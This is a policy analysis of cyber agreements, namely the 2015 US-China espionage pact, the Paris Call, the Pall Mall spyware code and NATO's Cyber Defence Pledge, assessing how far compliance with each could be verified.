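In June 2016 FireEye published a study of 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. The data came from its breach investigations, the client networks it monitored, and its threat-detection products. FireEye counted a compromise whenever a group entered a victim's network from outside. It had found 262 compromises since early 2013, 182 of them in the United States and the rest in 25 other countries and territories.

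The number of active compromises fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016 (FCW, *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says*, 2016). FireEye had tracked some 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013, but only 13 were breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China seemed to be keeping its word (Fortune, *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016).

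The dates do not support giving the agreement most of the credit for the decline. FireEye found that the decline began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the summit. Softpedia's *Chinese cyber-espionage operations at an all-time low* (2016) reported about ten operations a month around the time of the agreement and credited the agreement with the fall to that level. If ten is roughly right, about nine-tenths of the decline had already happened by then.

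The size of the fall is also less certain than it looks. The graph shows active compromises, so an intrusion that lasted six months presumably appears in all six. The total would then shrink if victims removed intruders sooner, even if hackers broke in as often as before. The counts for the last few months are probably too low as well, because FireEye published only weeks later and victims often take much longer to notice a break-in. But late discovery cannot explain a decline that had been under way for two years. FireEye also had little commercial reason to play down Chinese hacking, since it was best known for fighting it.

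A more basic limitation is that FireEye counted break-ins, while the promise concerned theft for commercial advantage. Its list of corporate intrusions after the summit includes semiconductor firms, a healthcare organisation, an aerospace company and a media company. Some groups stole passwords, and some packed up files as if to remove them, but FireEye did not report seeing business files leave any of these networks. Several of the files concerned navigation or American military projects and could have been as useful to an army as to a manufacturer. FireEye acknowledged that it could not confidently tell whether spying was commercial without knowing who eventually used the data.

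### Competing explanations for the fall

Each of the main explanations makes a different prediction about when the fall should have begun and which victims should have benefited.

| Explanation | When the fall should begin | Who should see fewer intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| The agreement | After September 2015, or during the talks just before it | Companies with commercial secrets, but not governments or armed forces |
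| American charges and the sanctions threat | After May 2014, with a further fall as sanctions came closer | Mainly American companies |
| China's military reorganisation and anti-corruption drive | Gradually after Xi took power in late 2012, with possible disruption around the reorganisation | Victims in all countries, especially those hacked for officials' private profit |
| Quieter methods | After the public exposures of 2013 and 2014 | Nobody, since only the recorded number falls |

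American pressure fits the timing best. The count was above 70 in the month before the indictment and began its long decline soon afterward. It dropped further just before Xi's visit, when sanctions seemed closest. FireEye suspected that Beijing had arranged this second drop to avoid embarrassment at the summit. That would still be a response to pressure, though perhaps a temporary one.

There is less evidence about changes in targets. About 70 per cent of all the compromises were of American organisations, but FireEye did not publish monthly figures for each country, so the overall fall does not show whether American companies benefited more than others. One group stopped attacking organisations in the United States while breaking into others in Taiwan, India and Japan. In a Reuters report carried by Gadgets 360 (2016), a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky said that the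 group known as Mirage had apparently made a similar move, from the American energy sector to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics.

American pressure could have caused these moves, but so could orders from Beijing to concentrate on state security. Xi was bringing scattered cyber units under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for their own profit. An officer who had been hacking foreign companies on the side would have had good reason to stop. The anti-corruption drive began in 2012, early enough to have contributed to the decline. The main military reorganisation came too late to have started the decline, because Xi created the new force responsible for cyber operations on 31 December 2015, though preparations for the reorganisation may have disrupted some units earlier.

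The 72 groups FireEye tracked also behaved too differently to have been following a single order. One used the same tools and servers against chemical companies in Germany, Japan and the United States from mid-2014 to June 2016, with no apparent change after the agreement. FireEye doubted that the state directed all the groups to the same degree, and thought that contractors, patriotic hackers and criminals were active alongside soldiers and officials. Unofficial hackers would be slower to respond to a change of policy in Beijing, and the agreement may never have covered some of what they did.

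There is some direct evidence of a shift to methods that are harder to detect. After a report exposed one of its main tools in late 2014, one group replaced many of its programs and added features to avoid detection. But it kept using some of the exposed tools, and FireEye saw no coordinated change across the groups. Better concealment could account for a fall of about 90 per cent only if nearly all the groups had become much harder to detect within two years. A recount several years later of intrusions from the same months, including those victims had discovered in the meantime, would be a better test.

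FireEye credited a mixture of Chinese reforms, public exposure and American pressure, and called the agreement one point in a longer process of change. That is a reasonable reading of the dates. The numbers were already low by September 2015, though the agreement may have helped to keep them down afterward. Its effect is hard to separate from that of the sanctions threat, which was probably a large part of why China signed. The agreement let Xi concede what Washington wanted without admitting past thefts, and it gave Obama a reason to hold back the sanctions.

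### When the theft resumed

In the RUSI commentary, Lewis writes that the agreement collapsed after a few months, as state and private Chinese entities went back to commercial cyber spying and the United States did not object. Taken literally, that puts the collapse in early 2016, when FireEye's count was at its lowest and American advisers thought China was complying. Both accounts can be true, because a government could carry out far fewer intrusions and still steal trade secrets in some of them. But Lewis does not identify the thefts, and FireEye's cases from those months do not establish that any of the intrusions broke the promise.

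The US Trade Representative began investigating Chinese technology practices in August 2017 and reported its formal findings in March 2018. A presidential memorandum that month, published in the Federal Register (2018), found that China "conducts and supports" intrusions into American companies' networks and gains access to trade secrets, technical data and negotiating positions. In November 2018, the Trade Representative accused China of a continuing state-backed campaign that was growing in intensity and sophistication (BloombergQuint's *U.S. Accuses China of Continuing IP Theft as WTO Launches Probe*). China's foreign ministry replied by pointing to a government paper on how firmly the country protected intellectual property.

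These findings describe continuing theft but do not show when spying increased again. The US government, which made the findings, was using them to justify tariffs, so it had no interest in emphasizing a period of restraint. Together with FireEye's figures, they suggest that commercial spying fell sharply between 2014 and 2016 and was a serious problem again by 2018 at the latest. The agreement itself probably restrained spying only briefly.

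The relapse is also evidence about what caused the fall in spying. If China had come to see commercial spying as illegitimate, its restraint should have outlasted a change of US president. If it held back because of a particular threat, the spying should have returned as the threat faded. If the reorganisation caused the fall, the spying should have recovered once the new force had settled in. The return of more sophisticated hacking fits either the threat or the reorganisation better than a change in China's view of commercial spying.

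### Unusually good conditions

Few other cyber agreements have had such favourable conditions. Only two governments had to agree, and each could threaten or reward the other directly. The agreement prohibited only commercial cyber spying, which China officially opposed anyway, and left both countries free to keep spying for national security. Neither had to give up access to the other's networks that it might want in a war.

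Outsiders could also see much more than they usually can. The victims of commercial spying are companies, and many of them pay security firms to find intruders. One such firm, FireEye, served 3,100 customers in 67 countries, according to *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Weedon, 2015). These firms can publish what they find without risking a government's secret sources. Their work raised the chances of discovery and public attribution, two of the terms in the condition for when a breach is worthwhile. But they could not reliably establish that a theft had a commercial purpose, so an accused government could always deny that it did.

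The penalty was credible too. The sanctions order named the forbidden conduct, officials had reportedly begun preparing to use the order, and sanctions could hurt Chinese companies that did business abroad. The threat was also conditional, since China could avoid the sanctions by changing its behaviour.

### Why the restraint did not last

Part of the trouble was that the two governments disagreed about what counted as security spying. According to Lewis's RUSI commentary, both thought it legitimate to spy on companies for national security, but China took this to include stealing purely commercial technology to build up its industrial base. On that view, stealing a civilian chip design could be a security operation even if a private manufacturer ended up with it. The agreed text did not define national security, and the ministerial dialogue had no mandate to settle such cases. Beijing also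 could not or would not stop private hackers from stealing from foreign and Chinese competitors.

The expected penalty also shrank. American officials made allegations about the renewed theft in 2018, so Lewis's remark that Washington did not object to it is too strong for the whole period. But the trade investigation did not begin until almost two years after the summit. If China expected no response in the meantime, private firms could keep detecting intrusions without deterring them.

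Faesen and colleagues emphasise that the agreement assumed relations between the two countries would improve, and that when they soured, China had less to gain from keeping it. They add that the tariff war reduced China's incentive further and turned the violation into a bilateral dispute, when it might have been treated as a breach of a rule that the whole G20 had accepted. The tariffs cannot have caused the original relapse, because the United States cited the theft as one reason for imposing them, but they may help explain why China did not resume its restraint afterwards.

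The tariffs also differed from the sanctions threatened in 2015. Cyber theft was only one of four issues in the trade investigation, according to Morrison's memorandum for the Senate Finance Committee, *China's Compliance with Certain Commitments on Intellectual Property*. The others included pressure on foreign companies to hand over technology. In 2015 China could expect to avoid sanctions by cutting back on one practice, but by 2018 it could have stopped the hacking altogether and still faced tariffs over the other issues.

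## The Paris Call of 2018

The US–China agreement had two parties and covered one practice. France took nearly the opposite approach with the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace, which President Emmanuel Macron launched on 12 November 2018. It had nine principles, and states, companies, city governments, universities and campaign groups could all sign the same text. Signatories did not have to pass a test to join or report on anything afterwards. The only follow-up in the text the French Foreign Ministry published was an agreement to meet again at two conferences in 2019.

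The Paris Call was new mainly because it included companies, which UN negotiators had kept out of their talks. In April 2018, 34 technology companies, including Microsoft and Facebook, had already signed their own agreement, the Cybersecurity Tech Accord. They promised to protect their customers everywhere and not to help governments launch cyberattacks on innocent citizens and businesses. Outsiders would have had trouble checking that second promise, which was one of restraint.

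### Nine aims and few prohibitions

Signatories of the Paris Call affirmed their "willingness to work together" on cooperative measures, and the nine principles are the aims of that cooperation. A government that signed promised to help prevent serious harm to other countries' hospitals, but it did not literally promise not to attack them itself. Nearly all the principles are therefore promises to act, even where they concern attacks that a signatory might carry out.

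| Principle | What signatories would work towards | Could outsiders see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Preventing, and recovering from, serious or indiscriminate harm to people and critical infrastructure | Sometimes, if investigators traced an attack to a signatory |
| 2 | Preventing deliberate, substantial damage to the "public core" of the internet | Sometimes, for the same reason |
| 3 | Strengthening defences against foreign cyber interference in elections | Hardly, since any improvement counts |
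| 4 | Preventing cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage | Rarely, because the purpose of a theft is hard to prove |
| 5 | Developing ways to stop malicious tools from spreading | Hardly, since any effort counts |
| 6 | Making digital products and supply chains more secure | Only in extreme cases, as there is no minimum standard |
| 7 | Supporting better basic security habits | Hardly |
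| 8 | Taking steps to stop companies and other private actors from hacking back | Yes, if a state legalised the practice or a company admitted to it |
| 9 | Promoting international norms and confidence-building measures | Only if a signatory openly opposed them |

Principle 8 opposes hacking back, which means breaking into an attacker's systems in revenge or to recover stolen data. It is the easiest principle to check because a law allowing hacking back would be public. But many countries already prohibited unauthorised access to computers, so most signatories gave up little by accepting the principle.

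The first principle goes further than the UN's infrastructure norm in one respect, because it covers activity that threatens serious harm as well as activity that causes it. It therefore arguably includes pre-positioning in a power grid. But a signatory caught doing this could say it had only agreed to cooperate on prevention.

The text applied to both an army and a small software company "in their respective roles" but did not define those roles. A town council could hardly protect the public core of the internet, which includes the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. A company could improve its own products but had no control over a government's intelligence operations.

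### Who signed, and when

On the first day the Call had 370 signatories, 51 of them governments, according to Microsoft's *An important step toward peace and security in the digital world* (2018). All 28 EU members and 27 of NATO's 29 members signed. Japan, South Korea, Mexico, Colombia and New Zealand were also among the first supporters, and the World Economic Forum (2018) named Chile, Lebanon and Morocco too. The United States, Russia, China and India did not sign.

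A year later the Call had more than 1,000 supporters. By February 2021 the list had grown to 79 states, 33 public authorities, 374 civil society groups and 688 companies, according to the German Marshall Fund brief *The Paris Call and Activating Global Cyber Norms* (Lété, 2021). Some companies joined even though their governments had not, including the Chinese telecommunications manufacturer Huawei, which signed in 2019.

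The United States joined in November 2021, three years after the launch and under a new president. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the decision at the Paris Peace Forum, Macron's annual conference on global cooperation. The European Union endorsed the Call at the same event, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace*, but its member states had all signed already. American support mattered more politically, although it required no change in American law or cyber operations.

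Recruitment then almost stopped. In April 2025 the official website, Paris Call's *For trust and security in cyberspace*, listed 1,213 supporters, only 39 more than in February 2021. They comprised 81 states, 36 public authorities, 390 civil society groups and 706 companies. The notice at the top of the page still dated from November 2021, when it welcomed the United States and the EU. The lack of updates does not prove that all activity had ended. France has since reused the name for a separate declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

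### New work and old work

France set up six working groups to make the principles more practical, and the groups presented their results in November 2021. One tried to recruit more supporters, another pressed for companies and civil society to have a voice in UN talks, and a third developed tools for signatories. The fourth group, led by Microsoft, the Finnish security company F-Secure and the University of Florence, dealt with norms and held workshops throughout 2021.

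That group's report, *Advancing International Cyber Norms*, contains some useful observations. A survey by Microsoft and the consultancy KPMG had found the norms "fuzzy", and organisations outside government, such as infrastructure operators, often did not know them well. But many of the recommendations are general. Under four different principles, participants recommended involving companies, think tanks, academics and civil society as well as governments. The published chapter on intellectual property still contains a note to the editor, "Grateful if you could make the following tweak".

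Participants also advised supporters on how to make norms acceptable to reluctant governments. They recommended stressing that protecting the public core would not inhibit intelligence collection, and presenting new norms as versions of existing ones where possible, because many countries disliked new norms. This approach may well win signatures, but partly by assuring governments that they will not have to change much.

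A project is more likely to be new work, rather than relabelled work, if it began after the Call and those involved had no reasons of their own to do it anyway. The best candidate is a guide to countering election interference, a subject Macron had put on the agenda, which the Canadian government, Microsoft and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, an American research group, produced together. Working group members described it as one of the most prominent efforts to implement the third principle. The working group offered no evidence on whether the guide made any election authority harder to hack.

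Other activities are harder to credit to the Call. The Tech Accord preceded it by seven months. Guidelines for reporting software flaws already existed, and the working group mainly wanted more organisations to adopt them. The group also suggested supporting technology companies' legal action against the spread of hacking tools, but these companies had commercial reasons to take such action. WhatsApp, for instance, sued the Israeli company NSO Group in 2019 for using WhatsApp to infect users' phones. The principles were also partly borrowed. The fourth came from the G20's 2015 statement on commercial spying, and an independent commission of experts had already promoted protecting the public core.

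The organisers also had no way to tell whether signatories kept their word. Lété found in March 2021 that nobody monitored compliance and no tool existed to track trends in it. Lété proposed a central office that would first collect information about supporters' projects and might later assess supporters' compliance. Each working group would also set itself measurable goals. One suggested goal, an annual percentage increase in signatories, would have been easy to count but would not have shown how signatories behaved. The fourth working group suggested a "social responsibility index" that would have graded companies that sell cyber tools but not the governments that buy from them.

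### Was breadth worth the vagueness?

Supporters value the Call mostly as a meeting place. Lété thought it was the best available forum for a wide range of organisations to discuss how to govern cyberspace, and that it could supply ideas to the UN even without a formal role there. Companies could contribute more than money and publicity, because they are often the first to respond to an attack and their data can help identify victims and perpetrators. Sharing that data with governments through the forum might make attacks more likely to be discovered and attributed, which matters more than adding signatories when a promise cannot be verified.

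This is a good argument for including companies, but it does not depend on the nine principles. Security firms published their findings before 2018, as FireEye did with its count of Chinese intrusions. The Call could have helped only if its supporters shared information that they would otherwise have kept to themselves. In 2021, more than two years after the launch, Lété recommended creating platforms for such exchanges, which suggests that the Call had not yet provided enough of them.

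Critics object that the Call attracted many signatories by requiring very little of them, and that the most important adversaries did not sign. Lété likewise saw the absence of the United States, Russia, China and India as a limit on the Call's impact. The Call's vagueness is probably the more serious problem. Russia kept attacking infrastructure after accepting the eleven UN norms, so its signature on a looser text would not have been worth much.

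The UN groups also accepted vague wording, but they got Russia and China to endorse the result. Neither country signed the Paris Call. With fewer adversaries to satisfy, the Call could have included more demanding commitments, but a detailed text would presumably have attracted fewer than 1,200 supporters.

### Spyware bought by signatories

The fifth principle, on stopping malicious tools from spreading, can be compared with what some signatories did. Spyware secretly takes control of a phone, letting its operator read messages, track the owner's movements and switch on the microphone. Private companies sell it to governments for use against criminals and terrorists. NSO Group's Pegasus is the best-known example.

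Poland, Hungary and Greece signed the Call at its launch. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) lists all three among the countries where significant abuses of commercial hacking tools have occurred. In Poland, someone repeatedly used the spyware Pegasus in 2019 to hack the phone of Krzysztof Brejza, who was running the opposition's election campaign. Jarosław Kaczyński, the leader of the party then in power, later acknowledged that Poland had bought Pegasus but denied that the government had used it against the opposition. In 2021, after forensic tests had found Pegasus on journalists' phones in Hungary, a senior politician from the country's ruling party acknowledged that Hungary had bought it too.

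The evidence against the Greek government is less direct. Researchers found that a rival product called Predator had infected a Greek journalist's phone in 2021, but the government denied buying or using it. Mexico had also signed the Call, and researchers found Pegasus infections from 2019 to 2021 on the phones of Mexican journalists and a human rights defender.

These hacks came after the governments had signed, so the Call did not prevent them. Buying spyware may not have broken the fifth principle, though, because signatories had agreed to "develop ways" to prevent the spread of malicious tools "intended to cause harm". A government could reply, perhaps truthfully, that it had bought a lawful police tool and was also attending meetings about the dangers of the trade. But each purchase helps fund the industry whose products the principle was meant to contain.

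The discoveries had consequences, but these came from domestic politics and export controls, because the Paris Call's organisers could not impose them. Greece's intelligence chief resigned in 2022, and Poland's parliament opened an inquiry after a change of government. The United States used its own trade law to restrict exports to NSO Group in November 2021, about a week before it endorsed the Call.

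### The Pall Mall Process

In February 2024 France and Britain started a narrower forum, the Pall Mall Process, to deal with commercial hacking tools and services, including spyware, information about software flaws, and hackers for hire. About 100 countries have bought such tools or services, according to a British intelligence estimate that Panagiotopoulos cited in July 2026. Companies and civil society could take part, but governments would make separate promises about their own conduct.

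They did so in Paris in April 2025, in the UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025). Its first 21 supporters included Poland, Hungary and Greece. CyberScoop noted that some of the 21 were confirmed or suspected users of spyware, while Israel, home to many spyware makers, was absent. The United States and five other countries joined later, bringing the total to 27, a third as many states as have joined the Paris Call.

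The code is non-binding, but it is much more precise than the fifth principle. Under the code, a government should have a clear procedure for authorising the use of these tools and should record each decision. Judges, parliaments or another independent authority should be able to review their use. Export licences should name a specific customer and a lawful purpose. Supporters also promise to ensure that their own use does not violate human rights, a commitment to restraint that the Paris Call lacked.

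Some of these promises would leave evidence. An inspector or a later parliamentary inquiry could ask for the record of who approved an operation against a journalist's phone, and a missing record would itself be a failure to follow the code. Other parts are much weaker. Of the code's 47 practices, 17 begin with "exploring", usually followed by "opportunities". A government can spend years exploring whether to exclude an irresponsible supplier and then keep buying from it.

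Doughty (2025), the British minister who announced the code, presented it as good for both governments and industry because it would help regulate the market while protecting national security. Human rights lawyers see a danger in that balance. Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, told Panagiotopoulos that the process moves states from denying that they use spyware to embracing it. The code does not cover tools that governments develop themselves, so it restricts states with large intelligence agencies less than states that have to buy their tools.

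Alexandra Paulus of the German institute SWP gives the process more credit. Paulus thinks that earlier initiatives gathered many states but achieved little, whereas this one brought together a small group to work on a specific problem. Drafting the code started new debates inside governments, which could matter if they lead to firmer internal rules. But Paulus warns that without some form of accountability the code is a mere declaration of intent. Many governments regard these tools as important to their security and are unlikely to accept accountability voluntarily.

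The next step drew less support. On 11 November 2026, 14 governments endorsed guidelines for companies that make, sell or finance hacking tools, although 43 countries had sent representatives to the conference. Under the guidelines, companies should vet customers and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk, according to *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026). Companies need only "consider" remedies for victims, and they face no penalties for ignoring the guidelines. *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) reports that campaigners asked for compulsory "kill switches", which would let a company disable its product after a sale, but did not get them.

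The narrower forum got further than the Paris Call on paper, and perhaps inside some ministries, but it has not shown that its code led any government to cancel a purchase or call off an operation. France and Britain hold quarterly workshops for the code's signatories and intend to monitor their progress. But Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that there was still no clear way to track what countries were doing and no real reporting mechanism. In *Tackling Spyware Abuse*, Amirfar (2026) argues that states should work towards binding, enforceable rules instead.

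For now, pressure on the companies has to come mainly from the governments that license their exports and buy their products. A large customer can insist on safeguards and refuse to buy from a supplier that ignores them. That gives the Pall Mall governments more practical power than the Paris Call's supporters had, but to use it they would sometimes have to give up a tool that their own police and intelligence services want.

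## NATO's Cyber Defence Pledge of 2016

At a summit in Warsaw in July 2016, the leaders of NATO's 28 member countries adopted the Cyber Defence Pledge, in which each promised to strengthen the cyber defences of its own networks. Because this was a promise to act, an ally that kept it could point to budgets, offices and trained staff as evidence. The allies also had a strong interest in one another's compliance, which the signatories of the UN norms and the Paris Call mostly lacked.

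One ally's weak cyber defences can endanger the rest. They could draw other members into a crisis, because NATO declared in 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5 of its founding treaty, under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. *Protecting European networks* (Besch, 2018) gives the example of an attacker who hacks Germany's railways at a time of tension and stops NATO reinforcements from moving forward. Shea (2017), a senior NATO official, adds in *NATO* that allies with strong cyber forces may not want to share sensitive information with allies whose networks are insecure.

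France had pushed for the pledge well before the summit, according to an InCyber article written from the French point of view. The article links the pledge to burden sharing, the principle that each ally should carry its share of the cost of common defence, and to Article 3 of the treaty, which requires members to maintain their own capacity to resist attack.

### Seven commitments and a yearly assessment

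The pledge, which NATO published in full, contains seven commitments but does not specify what would prove that an ally had kept them. The right-hand column below lists evidence that a reviewer could reasonably ask for.

| What allies promised | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| Develop the "fullest range" of capabilities to defend national infrastructure and networks | Senior officials in charge of cyber defence, and protection for the networks of deployed forces |
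| Allocate adequate resources | Budgets and staff numbers |
| Deepen cooperation among national cyber defence bodies | Joint procedures and regular exchanges |
| Understand threats better, partly by sharing information | Warnings and assessments passed to other allies |
| Improve skills and awareness, from basic precautions upwards | Training records and test results |
| Foster cyber education, training and exercises for their forces | Courses held and exercises attended |
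| Speed up cyber commitments they had already made | Completion dates |

Most of the pledge is worded as loosely as the Paris Call. Nobody set an amount for "adequate" resources. Shea understood the pledge to mean that allies would spend part of their growing defence budgets on cyber, with no minimum share. The seventh commitment only asked allies to carry out earlier promises faster.

But the leaders also ordered "an annual assessment based on agreed metrics" and promised to review progress at their next summit. The UN norms and the Paris Call had no such clause.

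### How the assessment works

Each ally begins by assessing itself. In the first round, according to Shea, governments reported on seven areas: strategy, organisation, procedures, threat intelligence, partnerships, capabilities and investments. They rated themselves on a four-level scale, from relative beginner to advanced. NATO's staff would then compare the answers, look for gaps and develop more precise metrics, so the "agreed metrics" were still unfinished when the assessments began. Defence ministers were due to receive a first report in June 2017.

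Besch reports that by 2018 allies were filling in the surveys at bilateral meetings between NATO headquarters and each ally's cyber security authority. These authorities were often civilian agencies that NATO had rarely dealt with, such as Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. The assessment focused on capabilities, such as whether an ally could monitor a network around the clock or trace an attack.

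The results could also influence NATO's defence planning, which sets targets for the military capabilities each member should provide. Planners had already set some basic cyber targets for every ally. Shea expected the assessments to produce more ambitious targets suited to each country's needs, and hoped that greater openness among allies would create peer pressure to meet them.

This is much more than the UN or the Paris Call offered, but it falls short of verification. Neither Shea nor Besch describes inspectors testing an ally's networks. NATO's staff can question a government's answers, but those answers are the government's assessment of its own work, much as an AI company's safety report is the company's assessment of its own. A government might overrate itself to avoid embarrassment or underrate itself to attract help.

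NATO has not published the countries' ratings, the detailed metrics or the annual reports. Outsiders can read the pledge and learn roughly how the assessment works, but not which allies fell short or whether they later caught up.

### What NATO has reported

Public evidence of results comes mainly from speeches. At the first conference on the pledge, in Paris in May 2018, Secretary General Jens Stoltenberg said that "almost every Ally" had upgraded its cyber defences because of it. The only country he cited as an example in NATO's transcript was France, which was investing €1.6 billion and employing thousands more specialists.

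At the London conference a year later, Stoltenberg said that allies had strengthened their capabilities, improved their laws and institutions, and devoted more money and people to the problem. NATO's transcript contains no figures to support this. A senior official repeated the list almost word for word at the fifth-anniversary conference in April 2021 (NATO, 2021) and gave more examples, including a new German security law and over $1.6 billion for critical computer systems and cyber security in the American Covid recovery plan. None of the three speeches included the number of allies that had moved up a level, although the assessment's four-level scale should have made that easy to count.

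Shea wrote in 2017 that 21 of the 28 allies had signed a new agreement with NATO on sharing intelligence and lessons from cyberattacks, one of the few published counts of a measure related to the pledge. Signing was a concrete step towards the fourth commitment, but it does not show how much information the allies shared.

In the 2021 speech, the official also called for "clearer and more measurable" resilience targets that would guarantee minimum standards, including for cyber defence. Five years after the pledge, NATO's leadership evidently thought the existing targets were too vague.

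Allies agreed on firmer goals at their summit in Vilnius in July 2023. Christian-Marc Lifländer, who headed NATO's cyber policy section, described them as "almost minimum requirements" and said the pledge had never included national goals. The goals are classified, according to The Record's *NATO allies’ new cyber pledges to remain classified*.

NATO may have revised the pledge again in 2026. Crowther (2026), in *How NATO is facing mounting cybersecurity challenges*, writes that the updated pledge requires security assessments in every critical infrastructure sector, notice of incidents within 24 hours, participation in joint exercises, and transparent reporting of cyber spending. Crowther does not quote the new text, and such open requirements would break sharply with the secrecy of 2023, so they are best treated as unconfirmed until NATO publishes them. Crowther also finds that the allies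 remain very uneven, since some have cyber forces among the world's strongest and some smaller countries lack well-developed ones.

### Would allies have spent the money anyway?

Besch agreed in 2018 that allies had begun to put more resources into protecting their networks, but doubted that anyone could tell how much of this was due to the pledge. Repeated cyberattacks had given governments good reason to invest without it. The two years of progress that Stoltenberg credited to the pledge included the NotPetya attack and WannaCry, which disrupted British hospitals and stopped production at several Renault factories.

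The national examples do little to show whether the pledge led countries to strengthen their cyber defences. The InCyber article dates France's build-up to a defence white paper of 2008, eight years before the pledge. France had also promoted the pledge, so it probably needed less persuading than most. The American money came within months of the discovery of the SolarWinds espionage campaign. Crowther attributes Estonia's strength to threats, mainly from Russia, and the Netherlands' to good education and a strong technology industry.

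European law is another possible cause. In the same month as the Warsaw summit, the EU adopted a directive that set minimum security standards and required operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks. Most European allies were EU members and had to comply. Only 11 EU countries had written the directive into national law by the May 2018 deadline, so even a legal duty worked slowly. A country that strengthened its defences in those years may have been complying with EU law, reacting to an attack, keeping its promise to NATO, or quite possibly all three.

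Comparing NATO allies with Austria and Ireland would help, because both countries were subject to the EU directive but neither belonged to NATO. If allies with similar budgets and a similar history of attacks had improved faster, the pledge would be a more convincing explanation. Researchers cannot use NATO's assessments for this comparison while the ratings are secret. They could use public indexes of national cyber security, but these mostly cover laws and institutions and would miss much of what NATO assesses.

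The pledge could still have affected how governments spent money they would have found anyway. Besch thought the pledge gave political support to officials already pressing for larger cyber budgets. Defense One's *NATO’s Most Urgent Pledge Isn’t 2%-of-GDP. It’s Better Cyber Defense* credited it with making governments more aware that cyber defence involved the whole of society as well as the armed forces. Both effects are plausible, and most likely in countries that had not yet suffered a serious attack. NATO's speeches do not name a country that changed course because of an assessment.

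### The 2 per cent target

Outsiders can track NATO's best-known promise, on defence spending, much more easily than the cyber pledge. In Wales in 2014, NATO leaders agreed that members should spend 2 per cent of their GDP on defence. NATO publishes each country's figure every year, using a common definition, so journalists and opposition politicians can see who falls short of the target. In 2018, Defense One noted, Stoltenberg and President Trump spent much of a White House meeting on allies' spending. A leader could hardly have used the cyber pledge in the same way without revealing confidential ratings.

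Published spending figures also let outsiders correct NATO. In March 2026, NATO (2026) announced that every ally had reported meeting the 2 per cent target in 2025, for the first time. Some of those reports were based on planned spending. By July, data on actual spending had put Czechia at 1.86 per cent, Slovenia at 1.57 and Albania at 1.48, according to *Defence Spending* (2026), a review by the Estonian think tank ICDS. The error became public in less than four months. Stoltenberg's statement that almost every ally had upgraded its cyber defences may have been accurate, but outsiders could not check it then and still cannot.

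The public 2 per cent spending target did not bring quick compliance. In July 2023, nine years after the Wales summit, more than half of the allies were still expected to miss it that year, including France, Germany and Italy. The European allies and Canada raised their combined defence spending from 1.4 per cent of GDP in 2014 to 2.3 per cent in 2025, according to NATO (2026). Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and American pressure probably account for much of that increase, so it is hard to tell how much the target contributed, as it is with the cyber pledge. Outsiders can at least see when spending rose and compare countries.

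A similar spending target for cyber defence would be less informative. Besch points out that software and hardware are cheap next to fighter jets, and that NATO has no simple formula for how much cyber defence a country needs. Governments could also reach the target by relabelling ordinary computer purchases as cyber defence. Asking whether an ally can detect and trace an attack is more useful than asking what it spent. NATO could publish some of the answers without exposing individual allies, for instance by announcing only how many meet each goal.

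### Cyber defence in the 2025 spending commitment

At their 2025 summit in The Hague, allies replaced the 2 per cent target with a commitment to raise spending to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. At least 3.5 per cent is for core defence, which includes military cyber commands. Up to 1.5 per cent is for broader security spending, and NATO's examples include defending networks, protecting critical infrastructure and strengthening the arms industry. The broader category has no minimum, and no share of either category is reserved for cyber defence.

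Allies reported their resilience spending for the first time at the Ankara summit in July 2026, according to Eurelectric's *Joint Critical Infrastructure Statement on NATO Resilience* (2026). NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicted that 17 allies would reach 1.5 per cent of GDP that year. DCU's *Don't Look Back in Ankara* gives an average of 2.31 per cent for core defence and 3.76 per cent including broader spending, which leaves about 1.45 per cent for the broader spending.

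None of these figures measures what allies spend on cyber defence, and ICDS notes that NATO's official spending figures leave out progress towards the 1.5 per cent guideline. An ally could meet the guideline by expanding its arms factories without spending more on its networks.

### What confidential review achieved

The bilateral meetings identified weaknesses in individual countries, whereas Stoltenberg's London speech mentioned only a general need to recruit, train and keep specialists. Besch reports that the real shortcomings were often in training and educating staff. NATO used the meetings to share good methods for recruiting and keeping specialists, particularly in cyber forensics, and often put weaker governments in touch with better-resourced ones. A public declaration could not have done this, because few governments would admit publicly to having too few people who could investigate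 a break-in.

This works partly because the allies have common adversaries and gain when a partner's defences improve, whereas Russia and the United States could not safely tell each other where their networks were weak. Even within NATO, though, Besch found that allies did not want to share information about their own vulnerabilities and preparedness with other governments. That undermines the peer pressure Shea had hoped for, because a government has less reason to feel embarrassed in front of its peers if its weaknesses are known mainly to NATO's staff.

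NATO also has no legal means of enforcing the pledge. An ally that falls behind may face harder questions, or receive less intelligence from partners who do not trust its networks. Reduced intelligence sharing could be a serious penalty, but it would stay private and might weaken the ally further.

NATO keeps the assessments secret from the people who could apply pressure at home. A member of parliament who doesn't know the country's rating cannot ask why it is still low. The public usually learns of an ally's weakness when an attacker exploits it, as Iran did in Albania in 2022, six years after the Albanian government endorsed the pledge. The American military sent some two dozen specialists to help search for intruders, and at the Vilnius summit a year later Prime Minister Edi Rama was still asking for more American money. NATO's reviewers may have known about Albania's problems for years,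 but the pledge gave them no money to fix those problems.

NATO has good reason to keep the national ratings secret, because they would show attackers which members have weak defences. The case for keeping the goals secret is weaker, because NATO can publish a standard without saying who fails it. It did this in September 2026 with its general requirements for keeping essential services running, as *Prepare, protect, prevail* (2026) announced. If it also published the cyber goals, parliaments could at least ask their ministers whether their country meets them.

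## The White House and Seoul commitments of AI companies

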